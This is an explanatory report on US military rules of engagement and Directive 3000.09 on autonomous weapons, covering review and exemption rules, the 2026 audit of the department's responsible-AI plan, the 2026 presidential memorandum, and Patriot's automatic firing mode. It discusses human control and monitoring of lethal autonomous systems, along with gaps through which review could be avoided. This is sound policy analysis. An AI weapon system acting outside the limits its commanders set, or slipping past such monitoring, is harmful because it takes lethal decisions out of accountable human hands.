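# Human-machine teaming, autonomous weapons and rules of engagement in the US Defense Department, 2016–2026

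## What rules of engagement are and how they reach a machine

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent military authority that set when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. In the United States they bind service members of every rank, including the crews of weapons that operate partly on their own. Between 2016 and 2026 the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, gave its forces a range of such weapons, along with software that finds or ranks targets. This arrangement is usually called human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems divide a task and adjust to each other. How much control people keep in such a team depends partly on the rules in force before the machine arrived, and partly on whether anyone has turned those rules into something a machine can carry out.

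ROE draw on the law of war, but they also reflect policy. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, explains that a rule may forbid what the law would allow. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits because it worries about world opinion or does not want to frighten an opponent into shooting first. A unit abroad for an exercise may be allowed to fire only in self-defence.

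### Standing rules, mission rules and how they change

The permanent US baseline is the standing rules of engagement, an instruction of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff dated 13 June 2005. The Army's lawyers still treated that text as current in 2020, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with many passages withheld, in response to a freedom-of-information request. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and the Chairman issues them. The Joint Staff's operations directorate maintains them with advice from lawyers.

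The standing rules of engagement (ROE) cover US military operations abroad and the defence of the homeland by air and sea. The standing rules for the use of force cover most other military work on US soil, including guarding bases. Under the standing ROE, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. Under the rules for the use of force, the Secretary of Defense must approve any weapon or tactic that the text does not already approve. A new device could therefore, in principle, need no special ROE permission overseas but need the Secretary's approval at home.

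Commanders fit the baseline to a mission by adding supplemental measures from a numbered menu. The measures reserved to the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the senior officer for a region or function) are mostly permissions, while those open to lower commanders are restrictions. Each headquarters passes the rules down and may add its own. In an example from the Army's lawyers, a task force commander wants to limit unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery or mortar fire at a spot nobody is watching. Superiors have set no limit, so the commander adds one before passing the rules on. Anyone who tightens rules that the Secretary approved must notify the Secretary. No supplemental measure can remove a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, although a commander may limit self-defence by its individual members.

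A commander at any level who finds the rules unclear, too restrictive or unsuited to the mission may also request different ones. The operations staff and the unit's lawyer draft a message in a fixed format, which goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with the authority to approve it, unless a headquarters along the way rejects it. *Rules of Engagement* advises that the request has to explain why the existing rules are unsuitable, because the people higher up believe they have already written suitable ones. One such reason is a mission that the earlier planners could not have foreseen, and a new kind of machine would often be another.

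The copy that the Department of Defense released includes sample messages. In one, a task force facing crime asks for authority to use riot-control agents, including pepper spray, to protect its people and buildings. Two others concern an imaginary border conflict between "Purple" and "Yellow". The first keeps US forces 50 nautical miles off both coasts and limits them to humanitarian aid. The second, sent after the fighting has died down, lifts the 50-mile limit and orders them to shadow the forces of a third country, "Orange", by every means short of armed force. The second message changes what crews may do with the same ships and sensors.

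### When a force may fire

Most decisions to fire in self-defence depend on whether there is a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop US forces from doing their job. An imminent threat need not be immediate, and whoever is on the spot judges whether it is imminent from all the facts known at the time. When circumstances permit, forces should give a warning and a chance to withdraw.

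Once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. Lawyers describe this as a shift from conduct to status as the basis for attack. The distinction matters for machines because a sensor is more likely to recognise a type of vehicle than a threat.

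Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before an attack. US forces have usually expressed it as "reasonable certainty" rather than as a percentage. It is a separate test from hostile intent. An operator may be quite sure that an aircraft belongs to a foreign air force but have no grounds to fire, because nobody has declared that air force hostile and the pilot has done nothing threatening.

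Air defenders work under one further order, the weapons control status, which sets how freely crews may fire. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "weapons tight" only at targets that they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything that they have not identified as friendly. An unidentified aircraft is therefore safe from a crew at "tight" and a target for the same crew at "free". (The automatic firing modes of systems such as Patriot and Aegis are a separate matter: they determine what the equipment does, while the status determines what the crew may let it do.)

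### The layers that bind an operator

ROE are one of several layers, though people often use the term for all of them. For someone operating a weapon with automated functions, the layers are roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who sets it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, by treaty and custom | Attack only military objectives; cause no excessive civilian harm; take feasible precautions |
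| Department policy | The Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs | How the department designs, tests and approves weapons; how staffs estimate civilian harm |
| Rules of engagement | The President, the Secretary and commanders | Whom forces may engage on this mission, where, and on whose authority |
| Tactics and training | The services and unit commanders | How a crew positions, aims and supervises the weapon |
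| Machine settings | Designers first, then commanders and operators | The area, hours, target types and munitions within which the weapon works |

Cherry and Johnson (2020), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stress that the law requires commanders, not the systems they use, to take care to spare civilians and to call off an attack that has become disproportionate. Both were serving officers teaching law at the US Naval War College. They see no legal objection to a weapon doing part of the assessment, so long as the commander is reasonably certain that it can. They also report that Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, worries that the duty to take precautions might be read as requiring human supervision wherever possible. They reply that the same reasoning could be used to demand extra safeguards for any weapon.

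The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main policy on the machines themselves. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the ROE. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) covers lists of places that forces must not strike and estimates of collateral damage.

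The Army's lawyers want drafters to keep ROE short by leaving out lectures on the law, safety steps for particular weapons, and above all tactics, since prescribing tactics reduces flexibility. This is sensible, but it means that much of what determines how an automated weapon behaves is in manuals and settings, and might not appear even in the complete ROE for a mission.

The department, for example, counts homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as weapons whose targets a person has selected, although nobody steers them at the end. This classification depends on tactics that require crews to fire so that, as far as possible, only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. Most of the human control is therefore in the launch procedure.

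### From a judgment to a measurement

A simple rule might be to engage aircraft showing hostile intent. The air operations section of the standing rules listed indicators of such intent, but the Department of Defense withheld them from the released copy. The sentence before them, which was not withheld, tells commanders that no list of actions will define hostile intent in all cases. The space operations section similarly warns that its chart of examples is not a checklist.

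A programmer still has to write a checklist, using what sensors can measure as a substitute for intent: speed, heading, distance and whether an aircraft answers an electronic query. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a ship's software marks an aircraft as hostile when it is within 30 kilometres, is heading within 10 degrees of the ship, is flying faster than 150 metres a second and does not answer the query. If the aircraft flew straight at the ship, it would arrive in at most 30,000 ÷ 150 = 200 seconds, which is a reasonable approximation of "imminent".

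An airliner with a dead transponder, descending at 180 metres a second towards an airport behind the ship, would pass all four tests. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second would fail the speed test, so the software would ignore it. Lowering the speed threshold would catch the drone, but also many private aircraft.

An officer looking at the same screen can ask what else would explain the picture. The standing rules list some possibilities to weigh before firing: the aircraft may be in distress, lost or hijacked, or its pilot may be trying to defect. The officer may also be able to find out more by radio or by sending a fighter to look. Soldiers at a checkpoint also gather information when they use signs, barriers and warning shots to slow a car, because the driver's reaction is evidence of intent. The Army trains this sort of judgment with role players who begin calmly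 and grow more threatening, so that soldiers learn to recognize when a nuisance becomes a danger.

The contrast has limits. An engineer can add a fifth test, such as a match against filed flight plans, and then a sixth, and each will remove some errors. The officer has only 200 seconds and may be exhausted. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, commanded the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that people can write target-recognition software to respect the law, and that it would do so without stress, hunger or lack of sleep. He gives no worked rule or test result, so this is a claim about what engineers might achieve. It also does not resolve the difficulty above, because software will apply a poor proxy as consistently as a good one.

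Other rules lose much less when translated for a machine. Cherry and Johnson note that ROE can restrict an autonomous weapon's potential targets, geographic range, time on station and use of munitions. A map boundary or a time limit is already expressed in numbers. The department's directive similarly requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or obtain further input from an operator. A machine is therefore likely to follow the ROE's limits on place and time fairly closely, but only to approximate their purpose.

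Rule changes are also handled differently for soldiers and software. When ROE change during an operation, the Army's lawyers suggest printing soldiers' new pocket cards on paper of a different colour and destroying the old ones. With software, someone has to work out which settings correspond to the changed rule, alter them and check the result. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that goes through senior review, the department asks for evidence that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

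### Degrees of autonomy

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by what the operator does, so even a sophisticated weapon can fall into the lowest class, semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as a person makes the selection. A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of a certain model that it encounters is therefore selecting its own targets.

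Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the operator-supervised subclass, an operator watches the weapon and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the popular phrases "in the loop" for a person's role with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" for a supervised one and "out of the loop" for a fully autonomous one.

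The phrases are handy, but they leave out how much time a supervisor has to object. A supervisor is "on the loop" whether that time is half a minute or two seconds.

The classes describe how a system is used as much as the equipment itself, and one system may have several modes. In a 2016 concept that Cherry and Johnson quote, the Joint Chiefs described autonomy as a level of independence that humans grant a system for a given task, adjusted to the mission, the risk and the degree of human-machine teaming. On that view, a commander can raise or lower a system's autonomy, and ROE are one way to do so.

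A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a person to approve, and does not fire anything itself. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a stand-alone program that only lists targets appears to fall outside it, even though a weapon that ranks targets with the same code would be covered. The worry with such software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who approves eighty proposals an hour has formally selected every target, but has had an average of 45 seconds to check each proposal.

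All of these definitions are meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which force damages people or objects its operators did not mean to target. The department includes in the term any collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. The department accepts some risk, but it wants the chance and consequences of such failures reduced to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job.

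### Two standards for human control

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. They may make those decisions well before any particular shot. The US government wrote in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. A person who sets a defensive system to intercept incoming missiles over one stretch of sea for one night could meet this standard without approving any individual interception.

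Many states and campaigners urge a standard of "meaningful human control", under which people must keep real influence over particular uses of force. The standard therefore applies to each attack as well as to the decision to deploy the weapon. It has no single agreed definition, but common criteria are whether the operator understood what the weapon would do in that place, knew enough about the likely targets and nearby civilians, and could still intervene. A nominal right to press a stop button would not meet the standard if the operator had neither the time nor the information to use it sensibly.

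### What the public can know

Much is public about how ROE work, but very little about the rules in force on a given day. The definitions of hostile act and hostile intent, the approval chain and the planning process are unclassified. The enclosures on air, sea, land and space operations are classified, and the 2023 release redacts much of their text, including everything under the heading "Air Defense Measures". A supplemental measure's number and meaning are each unclassified, but a document that puts the two together is classified as at least confidential. Mission rules are normally secret, and the threshold values in a weapon's software are even harder to obtain.

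Two published handbooks show the general form of rules of engagement. Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy and his co-authors prepared the *Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009) for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, after a three-year project that a professor at the US Naval War College had started. The Army's lawyers recommend it for exercises with allies, where staffs can go through the rules one by one and chart where countries differ. The Naval War College has since published the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a guide to drafting national and multinational rules. Both handbooks are drafting aids and don't identify which rules a US commander put in force for an actual operation.

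Accounts of real cases therefore rest on four kinds of evidence of unequal quality. A published directive is strong evidence of what the department required but weak evidence of what crews did. Official investigations reveal more about what crews did, but they usually begin only after something has gone wrong, and the public version may omit the rules themselves. A leaked document, or one that reporters have reviewed, can show the actual wording for one place and date, but not whether it still applied a month later. Press reports based on unnamed officials are often the only source for how a rule changed in the field, but outsiders can rarely check them.

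## Directive 3000.09: approval before a weapon is built and before it is fielded

Directive 3000.09 is easier to study than most rules of engagement (ROE) because the department publishes its full text. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version on 25 January 2023, when she held the same post. A commander writes ROE for a particular mission. The directive applies years earlier, while engineers are still designing the weapon, and again just before the department fields it. It therefore limits what a commander can later permit.

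Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the Defense Department and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The exclusion of mines is a large one on paper, since a mine goes off without any operator choosing the victim.

### What testing has to show

Before troops use a weapon with autonomous functions, the department must be reasonably confident that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes feasible countermeasures. The weapon must also complete engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, and be robust enough to limit failures and their consequences.

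Testing against an adaptive enemy is much harder than testing on a range. Software that reliably finds tanks in a desert may miss them when their crews cover them with nets, or may mistake inflatable copies for real tanks. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and coding errors among the causes of failure. It also lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a design team can't simply blame the operator for misreading a confusing display. Testers also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things nobody designed the weapon to do.

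A weapon that can't keep to its limits of time and area has to stop or consult an operator. A drone in that position can't consult an operator if it has lost its radio link, so it has to stop.

The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. It calls only for "acceptable levels" of risk, and it expressly rejects cutting risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

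Changes made to a weapon after its main operational tests also need testing. The directive refers to a system's operating states, meaning what it is doing, such as searching, tracking or firing, and to its state transition matrix, which sets out how it can move from one state to another. A software update that adds a new state needs tests tailored to that state. An update that lets the weapon go straight from searching to firing would change the matrix and may require retesting the whole system. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much of this testing a weapon needs. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change an operating state and so require new tests.

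The directive also sets requirements for a weapon's displays and controls. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions they are performing and which the machine is performing, see the system's status, and turn functions on and off by a clear procedure. All these requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the department uses. Weapons exempted from senior review (discussed below) must still be tested.

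### What the services and commanders must do

The military departments, which buy most weapons and train their crews, must certify that operators can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules, and ROE "that are applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". This is the directive's only requirement to consider ROE before there is a mission. In practice, a service has to guess what a future commander will order. If it guesses wrong, it may have trained crews for a weapon whose settings do not fit their orders.

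The directive requires combatant commanders to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, certification and operator training, and the class in which the department approved it. They must include these weapons in mission planning where appropriate, and may report operational needs through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Their most important duty for changes in the field is to make sure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from senior review.

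Commanders can tighten the rules of engagement (ROE) more freely than they can loosen them. A commander who wants a defensive gun to fire less often can add a restriction the same day. Letting the gun pick its own targets without an operator watching may require the agreement of three officials in Washington, which the ROE alone can't provide, even if the gun already has the necessary software.

### Two senior reviews

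An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group supports them, with officials from the policy, purchasing, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

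The directive defines formal development as starting at a purchasing decision called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Research before that point needs no senior approval. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition expressly includes prototypes, so a service can't avoid the second review by describing operational use as a trial.

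The reviewers check plans at the first stage and results at the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Trials have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or else stops or seeks input | No separate item |
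| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon, and technicians can reprogram it quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A system is in place to notice changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

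The gaps in the right-hand column matter less than they might seem, because the general testing rules still cover time and area. But the officials who make the final decision have no separate item about bystanders, which is a little odd.

A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define "substantially". This matters little for a missile that stays the same for fifteen years, but developers may retrain image-recognition software every few weeks. Each version might differ only slightly from the last, yet the twentieth could behave quite differently from the one officials approved. The main protection against this is the duty to monitor fielded weapons, which depends on somebody comparing the latest version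 with the original.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman. A combatant commander cannot request a waiver directly and would have to persuade one of them to do so. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so testing and legal review are still formally required.

### Four exemptions

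Most weapons with automated functions probably never reach the senior officials, because the directive exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a vehicle or vessel with people aboard, by engaging objects rather than people in a sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage objects in order to defend drones or other uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
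- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming a radar.

The exemption is narrower for weapons that protect people than for weapons that protect drones. To qualify, a supervised weapon on a crewed ship must provide local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or that threaten to saturate the defences. A supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat does not have to meet this condition. This is probably because uncrewed craft have nobody aboard to defend them, though the directive gives no explanation.

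Both exemptions for supervised defence are also limited to weapons that target "materiel", meaning military equipment. A supervised gun that picks out intruders on foot would therefore need the full review, even if it only guarded a fence.

The department's purchasing rules must require someone to document the decision on whether an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not assign that decision to the senior officials, and the working group advises when a service asks. A service could therefore avoid the review without requesting a waiver by interpreting an exemption broadly enough to cover its own weapon.

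### One weapon through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart that shows whether a weapon needs senior review. In an invented example, the Army wants a small drone with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area of 12 by 8 kilometres, where it circles for up to 45 minutes and dives on any vehicle that its software recognises as a certain model of air-defence radar. The crew expects jamming and may lose contact after launch.

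The chart contains four main questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the weapon follows the ordinary purchasing process. One is whether the weapon falls within an earlier approval or crews will use it only semi-autonomously. The answer for the drone is no, because it is new and its crew selects a model of vehicle, which is too broad to be a specific target group. The drone is also not a supervised defence for a crewed platform or a base, since it flies out to attack.

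The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't apply either, because it requires an operator who can step in, and this crew expects to lose contact. This case is less clear-cut, since the Army might argue that destroying the radar protects other drones flying behind this one, and the text doesn't limit the exemption to local defence. The last exemption covers only non-kinetic force, and a warhead is kinetic. None of the four exemptions applies, so the Army must take the drone to the senior officials for approval.

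At the first review, the Army would have to explain how the design accounts for vehicles that are not radars. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for the radar, each mistake is independent, and 200 lorries cross the area while the drone is overhead. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 33%. At night, with the same drone and software but only 20 lorries, it is about 4%. An approval for use at night in empty country would not obviously extend to a working day near a town, which is why the directive treats a change of surroundings as a possible reason for a new review.

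The officials would then have to decide whether 4% is acceptable, and the directive gives them no number to compare it with. They would presumably also want to know how often the drone finds a real radar first and what else could do the job.

Small changes to the drone would change the answer.

| Change | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The crew picks each vehicle on a screen before the drone dives, and the drone has no other mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
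| The crew normally picks the vehicle, but can switch to letting the drone choose | Yes | A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous |
| A ship's crew uses the drone against incoming drones in a massed attack, and can call it off | No | It is a supervised defence of a crewed platform |
| Guards use the drone, under supervision, against people approaching a base | Yes | The exemptions for supervised defence cover only objects |
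| The drone carries a jammer in place of the warhead | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment |
| After approval, an update adds supply lorries to its targets | Yes, again | The new targets fall outside what the officials approved |

### The policy does not require a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard people can meet when they decide to launch a weapon and set its limits. Many people believe that US policy also requires a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve every target, but it does not, and the phrase does not appear in the directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. An officer also misread the directive in the later case of drones over bases.

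The mistake is understandable. A service avoids both reviews if it keeps an operator selecting targets, which gives programme managers a practical reason to do so. If the directive works as intended, most US weapons will have a person choosing the target, even though nothing forbids weapons that choose their own. The incentive weakens if the reviews become quick or if jamming leaves the operator unable to select targets.

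There is little public evidence of how the reviews have worked. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons, though they had said it might be compelled to develop them if its competitors did. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) in an autonomous weapon.

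Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews are strict. An absence of known approvals might mean that officials reject weak proposals, that the services design weapons to fit the exemptions, or that approvals are secret. The directive's text is consistent with all three, which have very different implications for human control.

### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments object that the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. In the imagined case above, three officials could approve or reject the drone depending on whether they thought one human judgment, made 45 minutes before the strike by someone who never sees the vehicle, was enough. Either decision would comply with the directive, and the officials belong to the department that wants the weapon. Under a requirement for meaningful human control, critics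 could at least ask whether anyone understood the situation around that particular vehicle.

The US government replied, in the 2018 paper mentioned earlier, that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would leave a ship helpless against a dozen missiles arriving together. The government also argued that year, in a paper on humanitarian benefits that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated target identification and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On that view, requiring a fixed minimum of human control could sometimes lead to more civilian deaths.

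The ship example is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but a weaker one against having any minimum at all. The department's exemptions already distinguish objects from people, defence from attack, and supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. The department could turn one of those distinctions into a prohibition, for instance on unsupervised weapons that select people, without affecting the ship. Whether it should depends partly on how well such weapons would perform, and there is hardly any public evidence on that. The critics' term "meaningful" has no agreed threshold either, so a government could adopt their phrase and interpret it just as loosely.

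States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A formal group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group has considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban before such weapons spread. They cite the risk of malfunctions, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, and doubts about whether a machine can distinguish civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. The United States does not support a ban.

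The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a text that most others want. Outside the convention, the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Because the declaration is not a treaty, it does not resolve the dispute over a binding minimum.

### The 2026 audit of responsible AI

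The directive requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with the department's five ethical principles of 2020 and its 2022 plan for "responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Reviewers have to check both, so the state of the plan affects the directive, even though the plan also covers much software that isn't a weapon.

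The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The department had told GAO that it had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

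They compared the projects with six tenets from a 2021 memorandum. Most of the ten reported at least first steps towards applying the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six had identified risks in using it in an operational environment.

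The six teams that found risks are probably the least worrying, since careful teams look for risks. The answers about monitoring are more serious. A weapon cannot properly pass the second senior review without a monitoring system in place, so "don't know" would be a failing answer at that point. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the audit did not test the senior reviews. It also covered only ten selected projects out of 378, too few to show how common these problems are.

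Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that people should implement them. But the directive requires weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan, through which the department meant to put the tenets into practice. Project managers therefore have less room to treat the tenets as advice when they work on a missile than when they work on logistics software.

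Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO auditors counted 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible for the plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Its working council, where different parts of the department compare problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

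GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter with a meeting schedule and take action on staffing. The department accepted both recommendations, but it isn't obvious how it will carry out the one on staffing while its officials expect the posts to stay empty.

The restructuring also moved the AI office, whose chief reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under the directive, the AI chief monitors AI in autonomous weapons and advises the Secretary about it, and a representative of the office sits on the working group that supports the senior reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before development, so the AI office now advises on decisions that its superior helps to make. This might give the office's advice more influence, or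 it might discourage unwelcome advice.

### Congress and the order to revise the directive

Congress has added reporting duties to the directive in three successive annual defence acts. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Congress should therefore know much more than the public about how often the department uses the reviews and waivers, although notification does not give the committees a veto.

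In 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put policy on autonomy, and requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons, into federal law. A defense secretary could then no longer change them by reissuing a directive, because only Congress can change a statute. The bill also aims at "maximizing autonomy", so its sponsors evidently see review as compatible with building more of these weapons.

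Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The testing authority could matter for the directive, which relies on an independent test office to decide how much retesting a changed weapon needs. A command under pressure to field drones quickly might prefer less retesting.

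The directive does not cover software that finds or recommends targets when that software is separate from a weapon. A House proposal would address such software by requiring the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

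On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 2023 version had come more than ten years after the first. Yearly reviews would suit a technology that changes quickly, but weapon programmes take years, so a designer might have to satisfy several versions of the rules between the first senior review and the second.

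The order does not specify what the new text should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. That resembles the directive's provisions on monitoring and on switching functions off. The order also tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". An official who considered the two senior reviews unnecessary could cite those passages in favour of cutting them, while an official who wanted to keep them could cite the passages on testing and accountability. The order mentions neither the reviews nor the standard of appropriate human judgment. (Its terms for contracts with AI companies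 belong to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.)

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions rather than replacing them. Even a change of definition could have large effects. If "specific target group" came to include every tank of one model, many weapons that now need senior review would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need it, even if the review process itself did not change.

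No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Meanwhile, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for choosing its commander, creating robotics careers and consulting Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the memo without mentioning a new directive, but a one-page plan for setting up a headquarters would not necessarily include one. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, since the law requires notice only to the defence committees.

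## Patriot and Aegis: rules for automatic air defence

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Aegis is the system of radar, computers and missiles that defends the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Both can fire automatically if their crews allow it. They are decades older than Directive 3000.09, which exempts supervised defence of a crewed base or ship from senior review. Both have shot down friendly aircraft, and the official inquiries into those losses show in unusual detail how rules of engagement (ROE) work when a computer applies part of them.

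### How rules become settings

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few points at which they can influence the computer's decisions once it is on.

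Engineers took the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are far more objects to mistake for one another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no losses, and he thinks the war left the Army too confident in automatic mode.

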